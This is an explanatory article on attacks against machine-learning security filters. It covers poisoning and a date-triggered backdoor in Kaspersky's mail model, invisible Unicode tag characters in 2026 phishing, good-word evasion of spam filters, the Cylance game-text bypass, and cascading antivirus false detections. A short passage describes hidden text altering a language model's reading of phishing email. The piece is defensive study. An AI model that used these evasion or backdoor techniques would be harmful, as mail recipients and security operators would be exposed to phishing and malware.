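The security company Kaspersky tested a more targeted attack in the laboratory, on a model from its own mail filter. In *DeepQuarantine for Suspicious Mail*, Benkovich, Dedenok and Golubev (2020) describe the model, a neural network that reads only a message's technical headers. It temporarily holds suspicious messages so that the main filter can scan them again with newer rules. The researchers trained the model on 120 million messages and tested it on 40 million later ones, with about 40% spam in each set. Its precision was 99.8% and its recall 82.3%. In a four-week trial, it detected up to 30% of the spam that Kaspersky's filter had missed.

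DeepQuarantine's training labels come from Kaspersky's main spam filter, not from users. *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?*, an article on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, explains how an attacker could exploit this to disrupt a rival company's mail. The attacker sends messages whose headers imitate the rival's but whose text is obviously spam. The main filter labels them as spam. DeepQuarantine receives the headers and the label but not the text, so it learns to associate the rival's headers with spam. As in the focused attack on SpamBayes, every label is correct and the victim is a legitimate sender.

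The researchers simulated this by adding forged headers, already labelled as spam, to the data. They tried shares from 0.1% to 10% of the sample, with the same share in the training and test sets. The experiment therefore shows what the model learns from such data, but not how easily an attacker could get the messages past Kaspersky's other controls.

When the headers simply imitated the company's mail, attack emails had to make up about 5% of the training data before the model strongly favoured quarantining the company's real messages. That would be 5 million emails in a training set of 100 million, and Securelist expects that monitoring would probably detect so many.

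A backdoor needed a much smaller share of forged messages. Some mail programs put the date and time in each message's identifier, so the researchers put the date on which Kaspersky would release the new model in the forged messages' identifiers. This date was the trigger, the pattern that activates a backdoor. Forging 0.1% of the messages, or 100,000 in 100 million, was enough to shift the model towards quarantining the targeted company's mail on that day. The attacker would not have to insert the trigger later, because the company's own mail program would add the date.

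Precision and recall hardly changed in either experiment, and the figures from 2020 help explain why. They imply about 13.2 million correct alarms and 26,000 false ones on a test set of 40 million messages. If the model also quarantined 1,000 legitimate messages from one company, precision would fall only from 99.80% to 99.79%. Recall would not change, because it is calculated only from spam.

The poisoned test set made the problem worse. It contained forged messages labelled as spam, so when a model had learned from the attack to flag such messages, its flags counted as correct. An operator who draws training and test data from the same stream of mail could make this mistake without knowing about the attack.

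When forged messages made up 1% of the data, the backdoored model relied mostly on the date and, as a side effect, quarantined more mail from other companies whose identifiers began with a date. Complaints from those companies might reveal an attack that did not show up in the overall metrics.

DeepQuarantine only delays mail, and the system delivers a held message if the second scan finds nothing wrong. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of a risk of delay than of permanent blocking, although Securelist warns that a poisoned model could cut off the victim's correspondence with Kaspersky's customers.

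### Looking for a shift in the scores

Securelist considers the same three safeguards as Bursztein. It warns that attackers can get around limits on IP addresses with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), and that a golden set may go out of date as mail changes. It therefore favours comparing the new model with the old one.

Ordinary statistical tests did not work well for this. With large samples, they found significant differences even between two models trained on clean data. With small samples, they often found none, because the samples might contain no mail from the target company.

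The researchers then compared the scores that the old and new models gave to legitimate mail, using the Wasserstein distance. In its simplest form, for scores between 0 and 1, this is

W = ∫₀¹ |F_old(t) − F_new(t)| dt

where F(t) is the share of legitimate messages with a score of t or less. The distance depends on both how many scores move and how far. If 0.1% of legitimate messages move from 0.05 to 0.95 and the rest stay put, W is 0.001 × 0.9, or 0.0009. To learn how large a distance is normal, the researchers also compared models trained on clean data from different periods.

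This test distinguished the poisoned models in the first two experiments from normal ones. Securelist doesn't give a false alarm rate, so it is hard to say how practical the test would be for routine use. The test also requires past data that the operator can trust to be clean.

The test missed the backdoor in a third experiment, in which the forged messages carried a date one year after the release. No legitimate mail in the test had that date, so the backdoor did not affect the scores. A dark launch or an A/B test would miss it for the same reason. Securelist recommends auditing the training data for possible triggers and testing whether the model resists them. Rejecting identifiers dated a year ahead would be easy, but it would not catch a trigger hidden in another part of the headers.

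## Invisible characters in phishing mail, 2026

From February 2026, a phishing operation put an invisible character inside words such as "funding" in as many as 2.37 million emails a day, according to *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026), a report by two Microsoft researchers. This kind of disguise began with spammers adding innocent words to their messages. It can work at once, whereas poisoning a filter works only after the operator retrains it.

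### Adding innocent words

If a filter judges a message word by word, enough innocent words can outweigh the suspicious ones. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu added random words to one very short spam message and ran 1,000 versions of each length through two filters. With 100 common English words added, SpamBayes labelled 943 of the 1,000 versions legitimate and the rest unsure. The other filter, CRM114, caught every version.

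The SpamBayes result depended on the details of the test. When Meyer, a SpamBayes developer, repeated it in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks* (2004), adding 50 words got 319 of 1,000 versions of a message through the filter, whereas Wittel and Wu had got none through. Adding 100 words got 781 through. Meyer's message started with a score of 0.93, just above the spam threshold of 0.9, so a small drop was enough to take it below the threshold. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, notes another criticism of the original test, that its emails had very few headers, although most such filters rely heavily on headers.

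A year later, Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many words a spammer would need. They trained two kinds of filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One of them, a naive Bayes filter, scores a message as

log [P(spam) / P(legit)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legit)]

where the sum runs over the message's words and other features xᵢ. A word three times as common in legitimate mail as in spam adds log(1/3), or about −1.1. The filter flags the message if the total is above a threshold, so the spammer needs enough negative terms to bring it down.

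Random dictionary words backfired because so much spam already contained them. Words common in everyday English helped, but spammers needed between 845 and 2,110 of them to get half of the blocked spam through. Words common in English but rare in spam worked much better. The best lists needed only 112 words against one filter and 149 against the other. A spammer who could send test messages and see which were blocked needed only 29 or 9 words, depending on the filter, but had to send more than 60,000 test messages to find them.

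None of this changes how the filter classifies legitimate mail, so the false positive rate stays the same while more spam gets through. Retraining can undo the damage if someone labels the missed messages correctly. In Lowd and Meek's test, adding words found by sending test messages got between 63% and almost 100% of the previously blocked spam past the filters. After retraining on correctly labelled examples, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. But the added words came from the same lists before and after retraining, so the test shows only that the filters can recover from an attack they have been retrained on.

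Correcting the filter can also do harm. In *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006) tested POPFile, a personal filter that counted every repetition of a word. They added one nearly neutral word to a spam message 1,000 times, and POPFile let it through. From the scores they give, 61 copies would have been enough. A user who then marks the message as spam teaches POPFile that an ordinary word has appeared in spam 1,000 more times. In a second test, they sent three spam messages, each with the same three common words added 1,000 times. After they marked all three as spam, POPFile blocked a legitimate email that contained those words. All their labels were correct, as in the dictionary attack on SpamBayes.

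### Hiding the added text

Spammers hide the stray words they add because a hundred of them would make a message look odd to the reader. Most emails are written in HTML, which lets the sender set the size, colour and position of any text, so a paragraph can be in the source without appearing on the screen. In 2021, Microsoft wrote that its mail filter had been blocking messages with zero-size text "for many years".

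The method is still common. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million* (2026) counts more than a million phishing emails that used it between April and mid-July 2026. The emails promised expiring reward points or gift cards and contained hidden stories, small talk or project notes. Barracuda, which sells email security, adds that language models now let attackers write different filler for every message at almost no cost. Retraining a filter on one list of good words therefore helps less than it did for Lowd and Meek's filters.

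Hidden text can also mislead language models. If a filter passes an email's raw source to a model, the model may not know which words the recipient will see. *Too salty to handle*, by Cisco's security research group Talos, gives two examples with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. A short piece of hidden text changed the model's description of a phishing email from "neutral" to "positive", and another changed it from "Request Action" to "Schedule Meeting". Two examples with one small model don't show how often this would work against a commercial filter.

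Hidden text is an imperfect warning sign. Cisco Talos found it far more often in spam than in legitimate mail, but its comparison used about a month of messages that customers had reclassified. Those messages are probably unusual, because the customers disagreed with the filter about them. Legitimate newsletters also contain hidden content, such as tracking images or a second layout for phones.

### Splitting a word in two

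The 2026 campaign added almost nothing to its messages. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, contains a block of "tag" characters that duplicate the basic letters, digits and punctuation but are invisible in most programs. The block was created to mark the language of a text and is now largely obsolete. It became well known in 2025 because researchers used it to hide instructions from people while keeping them readable to language models.

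In the sample that Microsoft examined, the phishing emails had a single invisible space in the middle of financial words and contained no such instructions. For example, the recipient saw "funding", while the filter received "fun", an unfamiliar character and "ding".

A rule that searches for the exact word "funding" will miss it when invisible characters split the word. For a learned classifier, the problem starts at the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into words or parts of words before the classifier scores them. If "funding" has appeared in thousands of scams, the classifier has learned to treat that token as suspicious, but not the fragments the tokenizer produces from the split word.

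Suppose a filter flags any message whose total score is above 5. "Funding" adds 3, "loan" adds 2.5 and the rest of the message adds 1, for a total of 6.5. If the fragments of "funding" add nothing, the total drops to 3.5 and the filter delivers the message. To get the same total by adding good words, the spammer would need words that add up to −3. The effect on SpamBayes would be similar, because it ignores words it has never seen.

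Splitting words is an old trick too. Wittel and Wu listed it in 2004, when spammers used ordinary spaces. Microsoft reported in 2021 that attackers were increasingly using soft hyphens, which are invisible unless a word breaks across two lines. SANS Internet Storm Center's *A phishing with invisible characters in the subject line* describes a later message with soft hyphens in its subject and text. The tag characters were less familiar, so some filters that already removed the older invisible characters may have left them in.

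### A signature built for another purpose

Microsoft found the campaign while looking for emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants. Its researchers wrote a signature, a rule that matches a fixed pattern, for any message containing a tag character. The first version also matched harmless mail with the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain tag characters. After the researchers excluded those emojis, most of the remaining matches came from security products, mailbox providers and researchers testing the technique.

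On 8 February 2026, the signature matched about 21,000 messages. The next day it matched more than 1.3 million. Most of them came from about 150 sender domains whose names combined words like "capital", "boost" and "funding". The busiest domain accounted for 30,442 matches, little more than 2% of the day's total, so blocking any single domain would have made little difference.

The volume peaked at 2.37 million on 26 February. The Next Web's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word* points out that Microsoft also gives a peak of over 2.3 million on 11 February. The two dates are compatible because the earlier one comes from a chart that covers only the weeks around the start of the campaign. Weekday volume had fallen by about 80% by late March and dropped sharply again after 15 May.

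The campaign sent almost no mail on weekends. An operator who tested a new filter on a Sunday's mail would have found very few of the campaign's messages in it, and comparing each day with the day before would have shown a drop every Saturday that looked as if the problem had ended.

The signature's count of messages with tag characters rose more than sixtyfold overnight, which made the start of the campaign obvious. The overall figures would not have shown it as clearly. Microsoft detected an average of 80 million phishing emails a day in June 2026, so another 1.3 million is an increase of less than 2%, which could easily pass for normal variation. The signature's count also didn't depend on whether the filter had classified the messages correctly, because the signature checked only for the characters.

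A day earlier, the same rule had been a poor detector of attacks because most of its matches were harmless. During the campaign, about 96% of its matches were messages from the finance-themed senders. The rule's precision rose because the base rate of attacks rose. The increase was visible only because someone had already chosen to count tag characters for an unrelated reason. If the spammers had used another rare character, this signature would have missed them.

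### What the other layers caught

Some layers of Microsoft's mail filter check the reputation of the sender, the links or the sending computer. Others check whether the message passes authentication, and others check the text. Microsoft says that layers that did not depend on detecting the tag characters flagged over 99% of the messages. The Next Web concludes that the evasion failed.

For Microsoft's customers, that is mostly right. The 99% is also better evidence than a typical detection rate, because the signature identified the messages independently of the other layers' verdicts. Operators normally can't count the messages they missed, but Microsoft could check whether the other layers had caught each message the signature found. If the share was the same on the busiest day, fewer than 23,700 messages got past the other layers that day.

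However, the figure covers only mail that contained tag characters, so it excludes any messages the same senders sent with a different disguise or none. It also doesn't measure how other companies' filters performed, and the spammers may have kept using the trick for three months because it worked on some of those filters.

A catch rate of "over 99%" also doesn't show whether the invisible character fooled the part of the filter that reads the text. Suppose a filter has three layers, each of which misses 5% of phishing, and their mistakes are independent. Together they miss 0.05³, or about 0.01%. If a disguise makes the text layer miss everything, the other two together still miss only 0.05², or 0.25%. The filter's catch rate falls from 99.99% to 99.75%, which is still over 99%.

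To find out, an operator could measure what share of the messages flagged by the reputation layer got past the text layer. In the example, that share would normally be 5%, but 100% for the disguised campaign. Microsoft reports only the combined result, so the effect on its text classifiers is unknown.

Real layers are also less independent than those in the example. The spammers sent their mail through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing service, so the messages came from servers with a good reputation and their links pointed to the service's own tracking domains. Using it could therefore weaken several checks at once. If the reputation layer in the example had failed along with the text layer, the filter would have missed 5% of the campaign, or about 118,000 messages on the peak day. Microsoft's figure suggests that the attackers never disabled enough layers at once to get that much mail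 through.

### Normalising text

The most direct defence is normalisation, which converts different versions of the same text to one standard form before the filter analyses it. A filter that deletes tag characters turns the split word back into "funding", so its rules and classifiers work as usual. Some invisible characters have legitimate uses, but the filter can delete them from its own copy and deliver the original.

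Microsoft also recommends treating the characters as a sign of abuse, since ordinary mail almost never contains them. A filter that deletes them before counting them loses the evidence that exposed this campaign. An operator could also classify each message twice, with and without the characters. Any message whose verdict changes is probably an attempt at evasion, and the number of such messages shows how well the disguise works.

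ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that it had run a similar test on its own moderation system and that the system gave messages the same verdict with and without invisible characters. This suggests that the characters did not fool the system, but both verdicts could have been wrong. ActiveCampaign's service had still relayed the campaign's mail for months.

Hidden paragraphs are harder to remove than tag characters because the filter must work out how the email will look on a screen. Microsoft's filter can take a picture of the message and read the text from it, which leaves out anything the recipient can't see. Google trained RETVec, the component that converts text into numbers for Gmail's spam classifier, to tolerate inserted, deleted and substituted characters, according to Ars Technica's *Gmail's AI-powered spam detection is its biggest security upgrade in years* (2023). That should help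 with split words, but it would not reveal that a paragraph of innocent text is invisible.

### The campaign after 15 May

Microsoft says the wider operation continued phishing after it stopped using tag characters. Anyone tracking only matches to the signature, which fell after 15 May, would have concluded that month that the campaign was over. According to The Next Web, the security company Fortra had described the operation in September 2025, when it was sending AI-generated phishing emails to people seeking loans from the US Small Business Administration. It was already using ActiveCampaign then, but not tag characters.

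By then, Microsoft could recognise the operation by two other patterns in the messages the signature had found. About 98.5% of them had return addresses in the same format, and in two weeks that Microsoft measured, about 92% came from one block of internet addresses. These patterns can help find later messages without tag characters, but neither is enough on its own to block mail, because ActiveCampaign's legitimate customers send newsletters from the same addresses.

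## The 2019 bypass of Cylance's antivirus model

Adding innocent words can get spam past a filter, and a similar trick works for malware. In July 2019, the Australian security company Skylight Cyber added text from a video game to malicious programs. CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product from BlackBerry's subsidiary Cylance, then rated most of them harmless. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes this research demonstration.

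### Scoring a file without running it

A static malware classifier uses the contents of a program's file to predict whether the program is malicious, without running it. This is quick and gives malicious code no chance to act. The classifier first converts the file into features. For example, *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a public data set of 3.2 million files, represents each Windows program as 2,568 numbers. These record the file's size, the Windows functions it uses, how often each byte value occurs, details of any digital signature, and whether its text matches any of 76 patterns.

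Cylance's product used about 7,000 features. Skylight worked out that it calculated the score from the list of features, x, by three matrix multiplications:

score = φ(C φ(B φ(A x)))

Matrix A reduces the 7,000 features to 256 numbers, B turns those into another 256, and C produces a single number. After each multiplication, the function φ maps the results into a fixed range. The final score lies between −1 and 1. The product logged this score multiplied by 1,000, so logged scores could range from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most benign).

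Each of the 256 numbers in A x is a weighted sum of all the features, so a benign feature can cancel a suspicious one. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) identifies this kind of summing as the reason added content defeats many malware classifiers.

The added content doesn't have to affect what the program does. A Windows program file includes a table that the operating system uses to find the code and data. Windows ignores any bytes after the last section listed in that table (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026, *EXE-Bench*), but a classifier may still read them. Spammers must also consider how a message looks to its reader, but malware authors can add megabytes because victims never look at a program's bytes (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025, *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*).

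### From −852 to +999

Skylight began with Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords from Windows computers. The researchers changed one byte, which is enough to defeat a check for exact copies. CylancePROTECT still classified the file as malicious, with a score of −852.

The researchers then studied the product's code. The product compared all the text in a file with a stored list, and each match changed some of the model's input features. It also had exceptions for a few dozen groups of programs, including one named after a popular online game. If a file was similar enough to one of these groups, the exception could override the neural network's score.

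Disguising malware well enough to qualify for the exception looked too difficult because the comparison used thousands of features. But Skylight guessed that Cylance had created the exception after false alarms and had later retrained the network to recognise the game too. If so, the network might treat the game's text as strong evidence that a file was harmless. When the researchers added text from the game's main program to the end of the Mimikatz file, its score rose to +999. The roughly 60 kilobytes that matched the stored list, out of the game's 5 megabytes of text, were enough to raise the score this far.

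Skylight's explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. In September 2019, Skylight revealed that the game was Rocket League and said that text from many other games, including Fortnite, worked just as well. The network may simply have learned that text typical of games is rare in malware.

### Conflicting success rates

Skylight reports that the method worked on all ten of the most common malware samples of May 2019, as listed by the Center for Internet Security. In a larger test of 384 malicious files from online collections, the product rated 340 (88.54%) as harmless. To reach that figure, the researchers had to add the text to each file several times.

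CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public warning about the flaw, gives two other success rates, about 85% as reported and 50% in Cylance's internal tests.

The method worked on all ten common samples, which were malware that mattered at the time, but ten files are too few for a precise rate. A method that worked on 75% of files would succeed on all ten about 6% of the time. The 88.54% figure covers a broader collection and depends on the repeated additions. The 85% figure is probably an approximation of it.

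Chance probably doesn't explain the gap between Skylight's results and Cylance's 50%, since the probability of ten successes in a row at that rate is 1 in 1,024. Cylance may have used different files or added the text only once, but the warning gives no details of its tests. The CERT Coordination Center concluded that an attacker would need little effort at either rate. Anyone with a copy of the product could test each altered file before using it and discard the failures.

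These rates describe how files were classified, but an antivirus product can also stop a program because of how it behaves. Skylight ran some of the altered programs on machines protected by Cylance, and nothing blocked them. SC Media reported that Cylance disputed the term "universal bypass", and SecurityWeek reported that the company played down the impact.

### Cylance's fix

Skylight published its findings on 18 July without first telling Cylance, according to *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* (Loeb, 2019). Cylance distributed a fix three days later. The fix added tampering checks to the code that extracts features, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

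The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop Skylight's text from working and to make similar attacks harder to find. But it doubted that the fix had removed the general weakness, because the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It inferred this from successful attacks on neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition. It knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes them harder to manipulate.

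In September, Skylight reported that the method still worked on Cylance's home edition. Cylance had told the researchers that it had fixed the business edition, but they could not check this.

### Why test accuracy gave no warning

Developers normally test a malware classifier on files collected in the same way as its training data. Before Skylight's experiment, such a collection would have contained little or no malware with game text added. On those files, a classifier that treats game text as a sign of harmlessness misses little or no extra malware and produces fewer false positives on games. It can therefore score better than a classifier without this weakness.

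A few altered files in the test set would have done little to reveal the weakness, because they would hardly change the overall detection rate, just as a small spam campaign hardly changes a spam filter's. To find the weakness, a tester has to alter malware deliberately and report the results for those files separately.

Ponte and colleagues tested 30 Windows malware detectors on altered malicious files. They rewrote unused parts of the files or inserted content, including material from harmless programs, and measured how many files each detector still caught as the number of changed bytes grew. They summarised the results as a robustness score from 0 to 1. They also used unaltered files to calculate each detector's F1 score, a kind of average of precision and recall that is high only if both are high.

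| Detector | F1 on unaltered files | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees using EMBER features | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| ResNet18, a neural network that treats the file as an image | 0.97 | 0.01 |

The F1 scores give almost no reason to prefer one of these detectors, although the image-based one failed against even the weakest attacks.

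### Classifiers that only count suspicious features

A monotonic classifier can't lower its suspicion when someone adds content to a file. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, proposed using such classifiers for malware. If a higher score f means more suspicious, the opposite of Cylance's scale, the requirement is

x ≤ x′ ⇒ f(x) ≤ f(x′)

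where x ≤ x′ means that no feature is smaller in x′ than in x. In a classifier that adds up weighted features, this rules out negative weights.

Suppose an ordinary classifier flags any file that scores above 5. A malicious program uses two suspicious functions, worth 4 and 3 points, for a total of 7. Each piece of innocent text subtracts 1 point, so adding three pieces lowers the score to 4, and the classifier no longer flags the program. In a monotonic classifier, innocent text can't subtract anything, so the score stays at 7.

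Suppose a harmless backup program uses the same two functions but contains ten pieces of innocent text. The ordinary classifier gives it −3, while the monotonic one gives it 7 and flags it. Raising the threshold to 7 would avoid this false positive, but the monotonic classifier would then miss the malicious program. A monotonic classifier loses some accuracy whenever innocent features carry useful information.

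Herzog and colleagues measured this effect using 224,965 Android apps. They trained detectors on apps from 2021, updated them every month, and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. In one version of the test, a simulated attacker who knew how each detector worked added code from harmless apps to every malicious one, and the altered apps could enter the monthly retraining data.

| Type of detector | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, under attack | Monotonic, with or without attack |
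|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5% | 0.0% | 23.6% |
| Decision trees | 38.1% | 9.1% | 23.9% |
| Simple neural network | 37.5% | 17.4% | 13.1% |
| Herzog and colleagues' own design | 48.1% | 36.7% | 38.4% |

The figures are F1 scores. They are much lower than those in *EXE-Bench*, partly because only about a tenth of the apps were malicious, which makes high precision harder. Without an attack, the monotonic versions scored between 20% and 65% lower than the ordinary ones, so anyone comparing detectors on unaltered apps would always choose the ordinary version. But adding content could not hide any of the malware that the monotonic versions detected.

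The new design, MalSets, loses the least. It keeps only the largest value for each internal measurement instead of adding up the contributions of all features, so many harmless features can't outweigh a suspicious one. A final step without negative weights makes the score monotonic. MalSets also handles features that did not exist when the detector was trained, which most earlier detectors ignore.

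Its advantage over the ordinary version of the same design is less than two percentage points under attack. The gap is this small only with retraining, which assumes that human analysts label 400 apps a month. In a separate test where altered apps never entered the training data, the attacker got 96.5% of previously detected malware past the ordinary version.

The guarantee also requires features that added content can't reduce. Gimenez and colleagues note that some EMBER features don't meet this condition because they record proportions. If a suspicious byte value makes up 10% of a file, doubling the file's size with other bytes lowers its share to 5%. In their tests on 200 malicious Windows files, monotonic decision trees using EMBER features resisted every attack on 73.5% of the files, compared with 75% for ordinary trees.

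The monotonic trees resisted all the attacks when they used 40 features chosen because attackers would find them hard to reduce. However, they scored a random malicious file as more suspicious than a random harmless one only 76.2% of the time, compared with 92.3% for ordinary trees using the same features. The ordinary trees also resisted attacks on 99% of the files, so the choice of features accounted for nearly all the improvement.

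An attacker can still try to evade a monotonic classifier by removing or disguising suspicious features. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) found that monotonic classifiers were strongest against insertions, but that classifiers trained to withstand both insertions and deletions did better against unrestricted attacks. Monotonicity also doesn't prevent poisoning, including backdoors learned from poisoned files.

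Microsoft avoids much of the loss in detection by running monotonic classifiers alongside ordinary ones. It added the first to its Defender antivirus in late 2018, before Skylight's demonstration, and had three when it responded to the demonstration in 2019. The monotonic classifiers detected less malware overall than the ordinary classifier. But on an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of them blocked malware that nothing else in Defender caught. That count is better evidence of the classifier's value than its detection rate, though it doesn't show how many of the blocked files had innocent content added to evade detection.

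### How newer detectors perform

Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, used five automatic tools to alter tens of thousands of malicious Windows files. Their main target was the 2018 EMBER model, a set of decision trees that researchers often use as a benchmark. Of the files it had originally detected, 98.4% in one collection and 92.2% in another had an altered version that the model failed to detect.

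This may not contradict the robustness score of 0.80 that *EXE-Bench* gives to similar decision trees, because that score averages over attacks of different sizes, while Košťál and Jureček chose the most successful result for each file from several tools. Their tools could also compress or encrypt a program, and their detector used a stricter threshold to reduce false positives, which makes evasion easier. They did not check that the altered programs still worked, so some of the successes may be broken files.

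The model released with EMBER2024 was much harder to evade, and all the tools had difficulty with it. It also detected 97.6% of the unaltered files in the first collection, compared with 42.1% for the 2018 model. Newer training data and features therefore seem to have improved both ordinary detection and resistance to these tools.

Košťál and Jureček submitted the altered files to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. Most of ten top-rated commercial products resisted well, but some others missed many of the altered files. These results may understate how well the full products work, because the versions on VirusTotal may lack protections that customers get, such as running a suspicious file on the vendor's servers.

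Real malware can also evade detection without any of these tools. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that no product on VirusTotal detected at first but at least five detected a month or more later. On the ordinary test set, the EMBER2024 model scored 0.9971 on a measure that summarises precision and recall across all thresholds. When these evasive files replaced the ordinary malware, the score fell to 0.5722.

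Part of that fall comes from the base rate, because malware made up half of the ordinary test set but only about 2% of the second. A measure that doesn't depend on the base rate shows a smaller but still serious decline. The chance that the model ranked a random malicious file as less suspicious than a random harmless one rose from 0.3% to 4.6%. The files may have evaded detection for many reasons, so these results don't show how well the model resists added content.

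Košťál and Jureček found that retraining on correctly labelled altered malware generally reduced evasion. But when altered files mislabelled as harmless made up 0.5% of the training data, the share of altered malware that got through rose from 26.1% to 92.8%, while the F1 score on ordinary files stayed at 0.996. The classifier was trained on a narrow collection of malware, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

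A commercial product usually has other ways to catch a file that its static classifier misses. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical sequence in which the product checks for known malware, applies a static classifier, and then runs uncertain files in an isolated environment to observe their behavior. Running a file takes several seconds, so the product may skip that step if the static classifier's confidence is high. An attacker who adds content that makes a malicious file look clearly harmless can therefore also prevent the product from running it. In tests of a system built this way, the filtering that saved computing time also made the system easier to evade.

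## Antivirus firms that copied one another's false detections

Malware classifiers need labelled files, but labelling one can take an analyst hours, and millions of new malicious files appear every month (Joyce, Raff and Nicholas, 2022, *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time*). Antivirus firms and researchers therefore take many labels from other firms' products. Experiments in 2009 and 2010 showed that a false detection could spread this way from one product to more than a dozen others.

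### How a verdict becomes a label

Much of the borrowing goes through VirusTotal, which shows its scan results to anyone who uploads a file. The service started in June 2004 with 11 engines (the parts of antivirus products that scan files) and had 43 by July 2011, according to a white paper by the antivirus company ESET (2011). It also sent antivirus firms tens of thousands of suspicious files a day to study.

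Engines often disagree. The usual way to get a single label is to count the engines that flag the file and call it malicious if

Σ vᵢ ≥ t

where vᵢ is 1 if engine i flags the file and 0 if it doesn't, and t is a threshold that the user chooses. Zhu, Shi and colleagues, in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, surveyed 115 papers that used VirusTotal. In 50 of them, one detection was enough. *MH-1M* (2025), a data set of 1.34 million Android apps, recommends at least four.

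*MH-1M* chose that number by training a classifier on labels made with each threshold and comparing the results. If the test labels come from the same verdicts, a mistake that many engines share counts as a correct answer, as the forged messages did in Kaspersky's poisoned test set.

These labels come from other antivirus firms. Like the users who send reports to Gmail, these firms are outsiders, but their expertise makes their verdicts easier to trust.

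### Harmless files that spread as malware

A German computer magazine ran one of the early tests of this copying. Kalkuhl (2010), an analyst at Kaspersky, writes that the magazine created a clean file, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners on VirusTotal flagged the file. The results were presented at a security conference in October 2009.

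Kaspersky then ran a test of its own, which Kalkuhl presented to journalists in Moscow in January 2010. Reuters reported in 2015 that the company had created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that it regarded them as malicious. Within a week and a half, all ten files had been falsely flagged by competitors, with as many as 14 firms repeating Kaspersky's verdict.

Accounts of this test differ. Kaspersky Lab (2015) put the number of uploaded files at 20 rather than ten. Both numbers could be right if Kaspersky declared only ten of the 20 malicious and kept the rest for comparison. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) attributes the ten files to the German magazine, but it has probably merged the two tests. Kalkuhl, writing within weeks of the Moscow presentation, credits the magazine with a single file, and Kaspersky describes the 2010 experiment as its own.

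Dr.Web, a Russian competitor of Kaspersky, did something similar in about 2012. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity that the company had sent a testing laboratory two slightly modified files and explained that they were harmless. Seven antivirus products flagged the files. A week later, half the products flagged them, although Dr.Web's own product had never done so.

This is weaker evidence of copying than Kaspersky's test. Nobody planted the first seven detections, so several products may have independently flagged the modifications as suspicious. The account also rests on what Sharov remembered years later.

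Kalkuhl blamed the spread of false detections on comparative product tests. Some tests used hundreds of thousands of files, far too many for the testers to check, so the testers labelled many files partly by scanning them with several products. Suppose such a test has 10,000 files labelled malicious, including 100 harmless ones that several products flag by mistake. A product that flags only the 9,900 malicious files scores 99%, while a competitor that also copies the mistakes scores 100%.

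Other firms accepted much of this. In Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, Kalkuhl and ESET's David Harley agreed that the problem seriously biased comparative tests. They did not blame VirusTotal, whose operator had never endorsed using it to validate samples. Panda Security's *Automated false positives* added that no firm, including Kaspersky, was immune.

### Why agreement looked like confirmation

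Fourteen detections look like much better evidence than one, and they would be if each firm had examined the file separately. Suppose one file in 1,000 is malicious, and each engine flags 90% of malicious files and 1% of harmless ones. After k independent detections, the odds that a file is malicious are

(1/999) × (0.90/0.01)ᵏ

If one engine detects a file, the probability that the file is malicious is only about 8%, because harmless files are so much more common. If four engines detect it independently, the probability rises to 99.998%. If three of the four copied the first, there is only one independent detection and the probability is still about 8%. A user who labels a file malicious when at least four engines detect it would do so whether the detections were independent or copied.

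Copying can also hide the mistake from the firm that made it. If that firm looks up the file on VirusTotal, it finds a dozen competitors that seem to agree that it is malicious.

Engines can also make the same mistakes without copying one another. Zhu and colleagues had 65 engines scan 14,423 files every day for more than a year. In one group of six engines, the verdict histories were almost identical for about 98% of the files. The researchers caution that engines may change their verdicts together because they follow the same outside blacklist.

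The researchers also made 80 harmless files by running two ordinary programs through tools that disguise code. Legitimate developers use such tools to protect their software, but about three quarters of the engines flagged at least some of the files. Many engines probably treated the disguise itself as a sign of malware. Firms whose engines do this will make the same errors even if they never see one another's verdicts.

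Joyce and colleagues tried to explain why antivirus engines agreed in 25 million VirusTotal reports from 2006 to 2016. Their model of direct links between engines, such as copying, common ownership and licensed technology, accounted for about 61% of the agreement. This figure doesn't measure how much firms copied, because engines also agree when they are all correct.

Users can at least discount agreement between products known to be related. *ClarAVy* (Joyce, Everett and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that names malware families from antivirus verdicts. When related products give the same name, the tool counts them as one vote. It cannot correct for undiscovered relationships.

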